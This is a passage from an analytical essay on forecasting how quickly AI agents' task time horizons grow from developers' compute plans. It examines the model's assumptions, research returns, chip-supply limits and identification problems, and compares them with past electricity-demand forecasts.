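These are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers debug, so the training share is higher in FLOP. For example, if final runs take 10% of the money at 35% utilisation and experiments take the rest at 20%, final runs account for 16% of the FLOP.

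The forecast can survive a low training share, but a changing one causes an error. Let g_C be the growth rate of training compute, g_E that of experimental compute and g_R that of the two combined. Let s_C and s_E be their shares of research compute, which add up to 1. The research returns, λ/β, are the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows a 1% rise in experimental compute. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, effective compute grows at g_C + (λ/β)g_E. They show that this equals

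(1 + λ/β) g_R + (s_E − (λ/β)s_C)(g_C − g_E)

The conversion rule uses only the first part, which depends only on total research compute. The second part is the error from ignoring how that compute is split between training and experiments. This error is zero if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, since g_C − g_E is then zero, or if s_E equals (λ/β)s_C. At that split, moving a little compute from experiments to training adds as much to effective compute through larger runs as it takes away through slower algorithmic progress.

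Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible, but other numbers in their paper are evidence against the second. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's research returns. With that value and the one-tenth training share from their check, s_E is 0.9 and (λ/β)s_C is 0.095, so the first bracket is about 0.8. It would be zero only if training took about 51% of research compute, far more than at any of the three companies Denain and Wu studied. The forecast therefore relies on training and experiments growing at the same rate.

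If training compute instead triples in a year when total research compute doubles, and training starts at 10% of the total, the growth rates are 1.10 for training, 0.65 for experiments and 0.69 overall. The first part of the formula is then 1.35 and the error term is 0.36, so effective compute grows 27% faster than the rule implies. At a growth ratio of 1, the horizon would double in about nine and a half months instead of 12.

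Something like this could well happen. Epoch AI suggested in its 2025 essay on lead times that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even as growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share. The effect would be temporary. In the example above, training's share grows by half each year and reaches 51% after four years. Beyond that point the error term changes sign, and moving more compute from experiments to training would slow progress.

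Past changes in the split would also bias the estimated ratio. If training's share rose between 2018 and 2025, some of the horizon's growth came from that shift, and a ratio estimated from those years is too high for a period when the split is stable; it is too low if the share fell. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's split covers only 2024, so a forecaster cannot correct for this bias.

### Whether the computers arrive on time

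A plan may also fail because suppliers cannot deliver. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that OpenAI's contracts with the cloud company Oracle cover six gigawatts of data centre capacity, most of it still under development in September 2026. They also report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put supply at about 70% of demand, and that the chip designer Broadcom expects land, power and data centre buildings to determine when new capacity comes online. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

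A constant delay would not affect the growth rate. If every data centre opens six months late, compute reaches each planned level six months late. Growth slows when the delays get longer. If they lengthen by three months for every year of the plan, a year's planned growth takes 15 months, and the growth rate falls by a fifth.

Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between planning a project and using the result. Investors also tend to expand in stages, looking at the returns from one stage before paying for the next, so a longer wait at one stage delays all the later ones.

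In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. When Epoch AI accounts for lengthening lead times, it moves the date to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's totals from 2026 imply nearly the same growth in spending. However, Epoch AI is unsure how much lead times will slow growth, and some projects have gone much faster than usual. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

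The world's supply of chips sets another limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Companies with a small share can grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking capacity from others. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

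Growth in that supply has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In the earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimated that the total stock of capacity, rather than quarterly additions, had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate too.

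On average, OpenAI's plans fit within this limit. The totals of $600 billion and $856 billion imply that its compute grows about 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year after 2026. If the world's supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI's share would shrink.

Chip supply is a tighter constraint over the next year or so. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and it expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power will have grown faster still, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI would then need a rising share of the world's chips in the years when its planned growth is fastest. If some of that capacity arrives in 2028 or 2029 instead, compute will grow more slowly in 2027 than the plan implies and faster afterwards.

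## Why capability growth would be proportional to compute growth

The conversion rule works only if slower compute growth would cause slower growth in the time horizon. The past ratio alone cannot establish this, so Whitfill and colleagues derive the rule from a model with two equations, one relating the time horizon to effective compute and the other relating algorithmic progress to experimental compute.

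### From effective compute to the time horizon

The first equation is

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the time horizon and F is some function that turns effective compute, AC, into a time horizon. The researchers leave F unspecified, except that it must be smooth enough to have a slope at every point.

The equation's one substantive assumption is that A and C affect the horizon only through their product. A developer that quadruples its training compute and triples the efficiency of its methods therefore reaches the same horizon as one that triples its compute and quadruples its efficiency.

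The next step is to turn the equation into growth rates. Effective compute grows at g_C + g_A, the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. How much the horizon grows in response depends on the elasticity of F. Calling this elasticity γ gives

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

If γ is 0.5, training compute grows at 1.2 a year and algorithmic efficiency at 1.0, then the horizon grows at 1.1 a year.

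γ is the fixed-algorithm elasticity: if a developer trains a larger model with unchanged methods, each extra 1% of training compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent. Because A and C enter only as a product, a 1% gain in efficiency has the same effect as 1% more training compute, and the same γ applies to both. In terms of F, it is

γ = AC × F′(AC) / F(AC)

where F′ is the slope of F. Nothing so far makes γ constant. If F levelled off at high effective compute, γ would fall as models grew.

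### The ideas equation

A compute plan gives the growth of training compute, but it contains no figure for the growth of algorithmic efficiency. To fill that gap, Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from growth economics that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fits it. In the version for AI, experimental compute, E, takes the place of researchers:

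dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the amount by which algorithmic efficiency improves per year, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

g_A = kE^λ / A^β

Here k is a fixed number. The exponent λ measures how much more progress a developer makes at a given moment by running more experiments. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles progress. If λ is below 1, doubling experimental compute yields less than twice the progress, for example because some of the extra experiments duplicate others.

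The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (It is unrelated to the β in METR's success curve.) If β were zero, the same experiments would always produce the same percentage gain. If both exponents are 1, a developer whose methods have become ten times as efficient needs ten times the experimental compute to achieve the same percentage gain as before.

Economists have found that β is positive in very different fields, but its size varies a lot. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives a β of about 3 for the US economy, assuming that λ is 1. For Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, β is about 0.2. Chip density grew about 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If λ is 1 in both cases, the ratio λ/β is one third for the economy and five for chips, a 15-fold difference, so a forecaster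 needs an estimate from AI itself.

The equation also may not apply to AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones wrote the model for an economy whose research inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. They are mainly concerned about a future in which the number of AI researchers rises by orders of magnitude within a few years. But OpenAI's compute has been growing more than threefold a year, already far outside the range economists designed the equation for.

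### Why algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate

Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so that g_A is proportional to E/A, and that experimental compute (E) doubles every year. If algorithmic efficiency (A) grows by 50% each year, E/A rises and progress speeds up. If efficiency triples each year, E/A falls and progress slows down. The growth rate stays constant only when efficiency also doubles every year.

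The same reasoning works for any positive λ and β. Taking logarithms of the equation for g_A and following them over time shows that g_A itself grows at the rate

λg_E − βg_A

where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. When progress in algorithms is slow, this expression is positive and progress accelerates. When progress is fast, the expression is negative and progress slows. It is zero when

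g_A = (λ/β)g_E

In the steady state, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, is λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, g_E, so if g_E halves, g_A eventually halves too. The ratio λ/β is the research returns. For a given ratio, the individual values of λ and β affect only how quickly progress reaches the steady state.

If experimental compute stops growing, g_A drifts towards zero, even though researchers still find better methods. With λ and β at 1, efficiency would rise by the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the developer's existing efficiency.

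### Combining the two equations

Substituting the steady state into the equation for the horizon gives

g_Y = γ(g_C + (λ/β)g_E)

The last step assumes that a developer divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. If training always takes a tenth and experiments nine tenths, both grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. Replacing g_C and g_E with g_R gives

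g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g_R

so the growth ratio is

c = γ(1 + λ/β)

To treat c as constant, the researchers still have to show that γ is. They do this in a result they call Lemma 1, which starts from two observations: the time horizon grew at a constant rate, and so did research compute. Rearranging the equation above gives

γ = g_Y / (g_R(1 + λ/β))

Both growth rates on the right are constant, and λ and β are fixed in the model, so γ must also be constant. If F had flattened while compute and algorithms kept improving steadily, the horizon's growth would have slowed. F is therefore a power law, with Y proportional to (AC)^γ, over the range of effective compute that developers covered in those years.

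Proposition 1 follows because c is constant when γ is constant, so the growth of the horizon equals c times the growth of research compute. This relation is causal in the model, as the conversion rule requires.

A forecaster can apply the proposition without knowing γ, λ or β, because past growth rates are enough to calculate c. However, the proof covers only the years in which both trends were steady. To extend the result beyond those years, Whitfill and colleagues argue that F has behaved like a power law over many orders of magnitude and so probably is one. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the relation holds after 2025.

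### Checking the size of the ratio

The formula for c also allows a rough check, since separate estimates of γ and λ/β should multiply out to the ratio in the OpenAI trends, which is about 1. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which developers trained models of different sizes with the same methods. Together with the 0.95 they cite for λ/β, this gives

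c = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89

If research compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a ratio of 0.89 means the horizon doubles about every eight months, compared with a measured doubling time of seven months.

Ho and Whitfill calculated the 0.95 by using the steady-state relation in reverse, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They put efficiency growth at 1.1 a year. For inputs, they averaged the growth of OpenAI's compute spending, 1.3 a year, and of its staff, 0.85 a year, with a weight of about two thirds on compute. The average is 1.15, and 1.1 divided by 1.15 is roughly 0.95.

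This doesn't quite match the forecasting model, which doesn't include staff. With compute as the only input, the same data give 1.1/1.3, or 0.85. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, arrives at a value of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. It also lists a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The table shows the ratio for each case, with γ held at 0.454.

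| Basis for the research returns | λ/β | c |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute and staff | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI's compute alone | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Efficiency and research inputs both triple each year | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold a year, research inputs triple | 2.1 | 1.41 |

The first three results are close to 1 and to each other, but they all use the same γ, which is based on only two model families, and similar figures for algorithmic progress. The check shows that the model can account for a ratio near 1 with plausible numbers, but the check is too imprecise to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1.

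Whitfill and colleagues also use the first equation to estimate algorithmic progress. Solved for g_A, it becomes

g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

They apply this to all the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates, and get 1.265 a year, or about 3.5-fold. That is close to an earlier estimate of threefold a year, based on language models' performance in pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. The agreement gives some support to the value of γ, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

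### Why compute counts twice

In the factor 1 + λ/β, the 1 is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of experiments, which improve methods.

Suppose a developer doubles its research compute and keeps the split between training and experiments constant. With the estimates above, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon 1.37-fold. Doubling experimental compute eventually makes the developer's methods 1.93 times as efficient, which lengthens the horizon by another factor of 1.35. Together, these lengthen it 1.85-fold, and a little under half of that growth (in logarithms) comes from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a similar share of the growth in time horizons to algorithmic progress, 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%.

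Most of the practical disagreement about a compute slowdown concerns the indirect effect. Many people would accept that smaller increases in training compute lead to smaller gains, but it is less obvious that algorithmic progress would also slow. The next table compares the model with an alternative in which algorithms keep improving at their old pace regardless of compute. The table starts from research compute that grows 3.3-fold a year.

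| Growth of research compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep their old pace | Doubling time if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half the old rate | 11 months | 16 months |
| None | 16 months | growth dies away |

Halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about a quarter in the middle column and by half in the right-hand column. The milder slowdown that Kwa and colleagues expected lies between the two.

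### When better methods depend on scale

The derivation treats algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier that is the same for small and large developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various innovations. Together, the innovations they tested account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas an earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

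Most of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The largest contributor is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels.

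If A depends on C in this way, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency and a 1% increase in training compute can affect the horizon differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments that vary only model size would then measure the effect of training compute but not that of better algorithms. The γ of 0.454 comes from such a comparison, but the derivation uses it for both effects.

Scale-dependent methods are a second reason algorithmic progress would follow compute. Suppose a method's efficiency is proportional to C^δ, where C is training compute. Effective compute is then proportional to C^(1+δ), so the horizon grows at γ(1 + δ) times the growth rate of training compute. This relation is still proportional, but it doesn't depend on the ideas equation, because measured efficiency would rise as developers trained larger models even if nobody discovered anything new.

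Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stagnate however many new methods researchers found. But they suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because developers kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting compute limit, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and algorithmic progress might then slow less than compute growth.

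It is unclear how much of this applies to the years the forecast is based on. GPT-2 and its successors are all transformers, so the switch from LSTMs came too early to affect the trend between them. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer with 2017-style components improves with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one, as the multiplier assumption requires. They found one later change whose benefit depends on scale, a better balance between model size and training data, but its contribution was only 3.7-fold by 2023. However, their largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and the study covers pre-training, not the reinforcement learning behind recent gains.

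Their results also make λ/β harder to interpret. Algorithms may appear to improve exponentially when measured against one older method, and not at all when measured against another. Two researchers who pick different baselines could therefore estimate different values of g_A and of the research returns from the same history.

### What has to hold after 2025

OpenAI's past trends can supply a value for c, but the derivation needs five further conditions to hold in the years of the forecast:

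- F remains a power law, so that γ stays the same at higher levels of effective compute. If γ fell from 0.454 to 0.35, the horizon would grow about a quarter more slowly for the same growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues think a constant elasticity is the best guess, because another measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

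- The research returns, λ/β, stay fixed. If ideas became harder to find more quickly than before and the returns fell by half, c would also drop by about a quarter. New kinds of research could raise the returns instead.

- Experimental compute remains the research input that matters. Whitfill and colleagues leave out human researchers and AI systems that do research, which also rules out a runaway process in which AI improves itself without more hardware. Even if compute is the bottleneck, total experimental compute may be the wrong measure of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a version in which progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is proportional to E/C, which does not grow at all under a constant split. With no other growing input, algorithmic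 progress would die away and c would fall to γ, about half its estimated value.

- Training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total.

- Compute growth changes slowly enough for algorithmic progress to stay near its steady state. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress closes half the gap within months while compute is growing as fast as it has been, and somewhat more slowly after a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the steady state to last if AI systems start to accelerate AI research. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents and similar uses had grown 100-fold in six months.

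## What two steady trends can and cannot show

The growth ratio has a causal meaning only if the two equations behind it are right. OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025, and so did the time horizon. Other things also grew, including the number of AI researchers and the stock of published methods. If they grew steadily, no statistical technique can separate compute's contribution to the horizon's growth from theirs using the two trends alone. Economists call this an identification problem.

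### One observation, two unknowns

A more general version of the conversion rule is

horizon growth = a + c × compute growth

where a is the rate at which the horizon would grow if compute stood still, and c is the effect of compute growth. The conversion rule sets a to zero, which makes c equal to the whole ratio of the past growth rates.

Suppose compute and the horizon both grew at a rate of 1.19 a year in the past. With a = 0 and c = 1, the formula gives 1.19 for the horizon. With a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, it gives 1.195, a difference much smaller than the error in the measured trend. Both pairs of values therefore fit the past equally well, but if compute growth halves, the first predicts that the horizon will double every 14 months and the second about every nine months. The table adds two more pairs that fit the same past growth.

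| a | c | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 months | no growth |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 11 months | 28 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 1.19 | 0 | 7 months | 7 months |

For an agent that starts from a two-hour horizon, a slowdown that begins after 2.5 years delays one-month tasks by 1.2 years in the first row and about five months in the third.

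If both trends are straight lines, more years of data would not help determine the two unknowns, because every year gives the same pair of growth rates and one pair is not enough. OpenAI's compute series has this problem even though it covers eight years, and so do the best recent figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its total compute grew about fourfold in both years. Epoch AI warns that these figures are too few to establish a stable trend.

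A close fit between two trends is also weak evidence that they are related. The logarithms of any two steadily growing quantities correlate almost perfectly. The height of a tree that grows 5% taller each year would fit METR's horizons about as well as compute does, with a growth ratio of 24. The conversion rule would then wrongly predict that slowing the tree's growth would slow AI progress.

Departures from the trends would be more informative. If compute affects the horizon, the horizon should grow unusually fast after compute grows unusually fast. But the data cover one developer over a handful of years, and the compute figures depend on guesses about chips and prices, so most of the departures are probably measurement error.

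Whitfill and colleagues examine growth in research staff as one possible source of a. OpenAI's research staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. When they add staff to the equation for algorithmic progress, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which corresponds to an a of only about 0.12. The calculation relies on their γ from two model families and on Ho and Whitfill's rough estimate of research returns. It also covers only staff, not other possible sources of a.

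"Forecasting AI Capability from Compute Plans with a Constant Elasticity" also argues that hiring would probably slow along with compute, because the same investment pays for both. The conversion rule would then give the right forecast even though compute was only part of the cause. This argument holds if the developer runs short of money, but a developer that runs short of chips or electricity instead can still afford to hire.

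### From one path to every path

Whitfill and colleagues' proof that γ is constant (their Lemma 1) applies to the path OpenAI followed. On that path, each level of compute came with a particular date, number of researchers and stock of published methods. A slower compute plan changes these pairings. If a developer reaches the compute it planned for 2028 in 2030 instead, it has two more years of other people's discoveries to draw on.

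The model assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute and that algorithmic efficiency depends only on the developer's own experiments, so the date itself has no effect. Therefore, if the elasticity is constant along one path, it is constant along every path through the same range of effective compute. If the horizon also depended on outside discoveries, a different elasticity could produce the same steady record.

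Steady growth can also hide two changes that cancel out. Suppose γ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 over the fitting period while the growth of effective compute rose from 2.4 to 3.0 a year because algorithmic progress was accelerating. The horizon would have grown at 1.2 a year throughout. The proof's assumption that steady growth in experimental compute produces steady algorithmic progress excludes this case, but the horizon trend cannot confirm that assumption. If algorithmic progress then stopped accelerating while γ kept falling, the horizon would slow down even if compute growth did not change.

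Whitfill and colleagues note that their tests on the Llama and Qwen model families cannot distinguish their model from others in which γ is constant. The version with a = 0.6 and c = 0.5 could be one of these.

*Forecasting AI Capability from Compute Plans with a Constant Elasticity* cautions that the relationship may not hold "out of distribution after 2025." Besides covering later years, a forecast for 2033 applies the ratio to larger amounts of compute than anyone used in the fitting period, and to a growth rate that OpenAI did not have in those years. The ratio could hold for larger amounts of compute but fail at a different growth rate.

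### Models that pay for their own compute

Better models also bring in the money that buys compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, while demand was growing fastest for coding and agent work. In April, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity. It also agreed to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

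This loop can make the growth ratio misleading. Suppose, as an extreme case, that compute has no effect on the time horizon, a developer's revenue is proportional to the horizon, and the developer spends a fixed share of that revenue on compute at constant prices. Compute then grows exactly as fast as the horizon, so the ratio is 1. A forecaster using that ratio would predict that halving compute growth would halve the horizon's growth, but it would have no effect.

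Compute clearly has some effect, since larger models usually outperform smaller ones trained by the same methods. But if part of the horizon's growth has other causes, and that growth then leads to more spending on compute, the ratio overstates compute's effect.

The loop was probably weaker at the start of the fitting period. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, its customers could have paid for only a small part of its compute, and investors paid for most of the rest. But investors also respond to capability, both to what existing models can do and to what they expect of the next ones. Compute bought before a better model exists can therefore be partly a result of that model's expected capability.

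How well the rule works therefore depends on what caused the slowdown. If a chip factory opens late, compute growth falls for a reason unrelated to the models, and the forecaster needs the true effect of compute on capability. If new models disappoint customers, revenue falls short and the developer cuts its orders, so capability slowed before compute did. The old ratio might describe this second case quite well and still exaggerate how much a late factory would slow capability.

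Using a compute plan as the input is also somewhat circular. A developer that plans to pay for its computers out of revenue has already forecast how useful its models will be. If the models turn out better than the forecaster expects, the developer will probably earn more and buy more compute than it planned.

### When the driver changes course

Economists have long fitted relations in one period and used them in another. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another because people change their behaviour. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique. For example, prices and wages tend to rise faster in booms than in slumps, and some economists had inferred that permanent inflation would produce a permanent boom. But once workers and firms expect inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and the boom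 fades.

AI developers also adapt to how fast they expect their compute to grow. When it was growing quickly, they had good reason to favour methods that use a lot of it. A developer that expects slow growth has more reason to hire researchers and look for methods that save compute. Both responses would reduce the slowdown in capability growth, so a ratio estimated from years of fast compute growth would overstate that slowdown.

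Economists dispute how much such responses matter in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995) searched the Social Science Citation Index for articles that cite Lucas and, in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reported virtually no empirical evidence that the critique holds. Tests on British money demand, and on many other economic relations, contradicted it. So a change in compute growth need not break the ratio. But a forecaster cannot run the same kind of test on OpenAI's data, because the test requires a driver whose trend has changed.

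Those tests check for super exogeneity, which Engle, Hendry and Richard defined in 1983. A driver is super exogenous for a relation if the relation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates the driver changes. *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2008) breaks this into three requirements. The estimated coefficient must be constant over the sample, it must equal the effect the researcher wants to know, and it must stay the same under the changes in the driver that the researcher has in mind.

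For the compute forecast, the steady trends support only the first requirement. The second requirement fails if a is not zero, because the ratio then differs from the effect of compute. The third concerns what happens after compute growth slows, which OpenAI's record up to 2025 cannot show. Hendry and Santos note that no relation can survive every change, so anyone claiming super exogeneity has to specify the changes it covers. For example, the growth ratio might well hold if OpenAI's compute growth dropped by a tenth but fail if it dropped by three quarters.

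They also show that a researcher can easily miss a broken relation. In a simulation with two linked series, they changed every coefficient for the last quarter of the sample but left the long-run averages the same. A standard test for breaks detected the change in fewer than 15% of runs. When they shifted the averages instead, even for a single period, the test detected the shift almost every time. A forecaster who wants to test the growth ratio therefore needs a clear shift in the average growth rate of compute.

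Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, criticises the 1983 definition as ambiguous and proposes a simpler one. A driver qualifies if the outcomes seen when it happens to take some value match those an experimenter would get by setting it to that value. For AI, the experiment would be to halve a developer's compute growth, for reasons unrelated to its models, and then measure the horizon. Pearl also argues that a joint probability distribution carries no causal information on its own. Even perfect data on how compute and the horizon moved together would have to be combined with assumptions about what causes what.

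### US electricity demand before and after 1973

American electricity companies relied on a steady trend until it ended. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, electricity use grew 6.7% a year from 1960 to 1973 and 2.0% a year from 1973 to 1983. It grew about twice as fast as gross national product in the first period and at about the same rate in the second.

The US Office of Technology Assessment reported in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984) that most companies in the early 1970s extended the trend without considering GNP or the price of electricity. In 1972, they overestimated the capacity they would build by 25% for the late 1970s and by 60% for the early 1980s. They cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983.

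A constant-ratio forecast would have been closer than the trend but still too high. With a ratio near 1, GNP must have grown about 2% a year after 1973. The table compares the trend with the forecast of someone who knew that growth rate in advance and applied the old ratio of 2.

| Method | Yearly growth | Electricity use in 1983 (1973 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the old trend | 6.7% | 191 |
| Old ratio with the correct GNP growth | 4% | 148 |
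| Actual | 2.0% | 122 |

Using the old ratio removes more than half of the error but still leaves an overestimate of about a fifth, even when the driver is known perfectly.

One explanation for the lower ratio is that electricity prices, which had fallen for 20 years in real terms, rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982. While GNP rose steadily and prices fell steadily, the ratio of 2 combined the effects of both. Falling prices had contributed a positive a in the formula above, and a turned negative when prices rose. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a retrospective on the industry's forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown, and that they either expected the high prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

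The National Academies offer another explanation: the underlying relation may not have changed. From 1947 to 1983, each extra dollar of GNP (in 1972 prices) went with about 2.12 extra kilowatt-hours of electricity. In the early years, the country used an average of only 0.6 to 0.8 kilowatt-hours per dollar, so 1% more GNP meant roughly 3% more electricity. By 1983 the average was 1.57, and 1% more GNP meant about 1.35% more electricity. Because the straight line relating electricity to GNP does not pass through zero, the growth ratio falls along it without any break. However, the most recent points lay below the line, so there may have been a break as well.

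Forecasters took a long time to adjust. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) reports that in 1977 the industry still expected growth of 5.7% a year over the next decade, and that it then lowered its forecast every year until 1987. Refitting the relation did not always make it reliable. In Britain, energy-demand elasticities from before 1974 could not explain how customers responded to the price rises of the 1970s. *Are Price & Income Elasticities of Demand Constant?* reports that estimates which included those years also failed when prices fell in the mid-1980s.

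### Evidence that could separate the cases

A change in compute growth would supply the missing second observation. If compute growth fell from 1.19 to 0.6 a year and horizon growth fell from 1.19 to 0.9, then c would be 0.29/0.59, or about 0.5, and a would be about 0.6. This assumes that a stays the same. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but a forecaster can use that change only if they also know how research compute grew over the same period.

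After compute growth halves, the gap between the forecasts with c = 1 and c = 0.5 grows by about 35% a year, so it would take 2.3 years for them to differ by a factor of two. METR's usual error for a single model is also about a factor of two, although comparing several models would reveal the difference sooner. If growth slowed only from fourfold to threefold a year, it would take almost five years for the forecasts to differ by a factor of two.

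A slowdown in compute growth caused by limited chip supply would be the most useful kind, because it would not be a response to disappointing models. Epoch AI thinks one could begin within a few years, once OpenAI and Anthropic have less room to take capacity from others.

Comparing developers could provide evidence sooner, but so far it has not been very informative. Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Yet METR's central estimate of the horizon was about 1.8 times as long for Claude Opus 4.5 as for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The intervals for the two models overlap widely, and the bills include the cost of serving customers. A lasting difference in skill between the companies could also explain the gap without affecting c. To estimate c, a forecaster needs developers whose compute grew at different rates, and these two companies' spending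 grew at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI knows too little about compute at Google DeepMind or Meta's AI lab to measure how fast it grew.

A company whose compute stood still could also keep improving by copying methods that rivals discovered with their own compute. A comparison between companies would then show a large value of a, even if progress would stop once every developer's compute stopped growing. That value would hold for a single company that falls behind but not for an industry-wide slowdown.

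Experiments that hold algorithms fixed avoid several of these problems. When a developer trains small and large models with the same methods, nothing else has time to advance, and revenue does not affect which model gets more compute. Such experiments measure γ, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 0.45. If that value holds for leading models, c should be at least 0.45, since larger training runs help even when experiments do not.

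With past growth rates of 1.19 and c = 0.45, a is about 0.65. In this case, algorithms improve at their old pace whatever happens to compute, and halving compute growth lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to nine. With a = 0, the doubling time lengthens to 14 months. To narrow the range between nine and 14 months, researchers would have to vary the compute available for experiments and measure how much more slowly methods improve.

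## The power law between effective compute and task length

The conversion rule assumes that the next tenfold increase in compute will lengthen the time horizon by the same factor as the last one. This requires γ, the fixed-algorithm elasticity, to stay constant as models grow. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, whether γ stays constant depends on F, the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

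The elasticity γ is constant only if the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. If every tenfold increase in effective compute instead added 30 minutes to the horizon, a 30-minute horizon would double on the first step, grow by half on the second and by a third on the next, so γ would keep falling.

The power law can be written as

ln Y = α + γ ln A + γ ln C

where α is a fixed number. It makes two predictions that researchers can test. On a chart with logarithmic scales, models that share the same algorithms should lie on a straight line with slope γ. Models with better algorithms should lie on a higher line with the same slope.

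### The Llama and Qwen tests

Whitfill and colleagues tested both predictions on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models within each family differ mostly in compute. The researchers chose these families partly because they involve little distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation would distort the comparison by making the small model better than its own training compute could explain.

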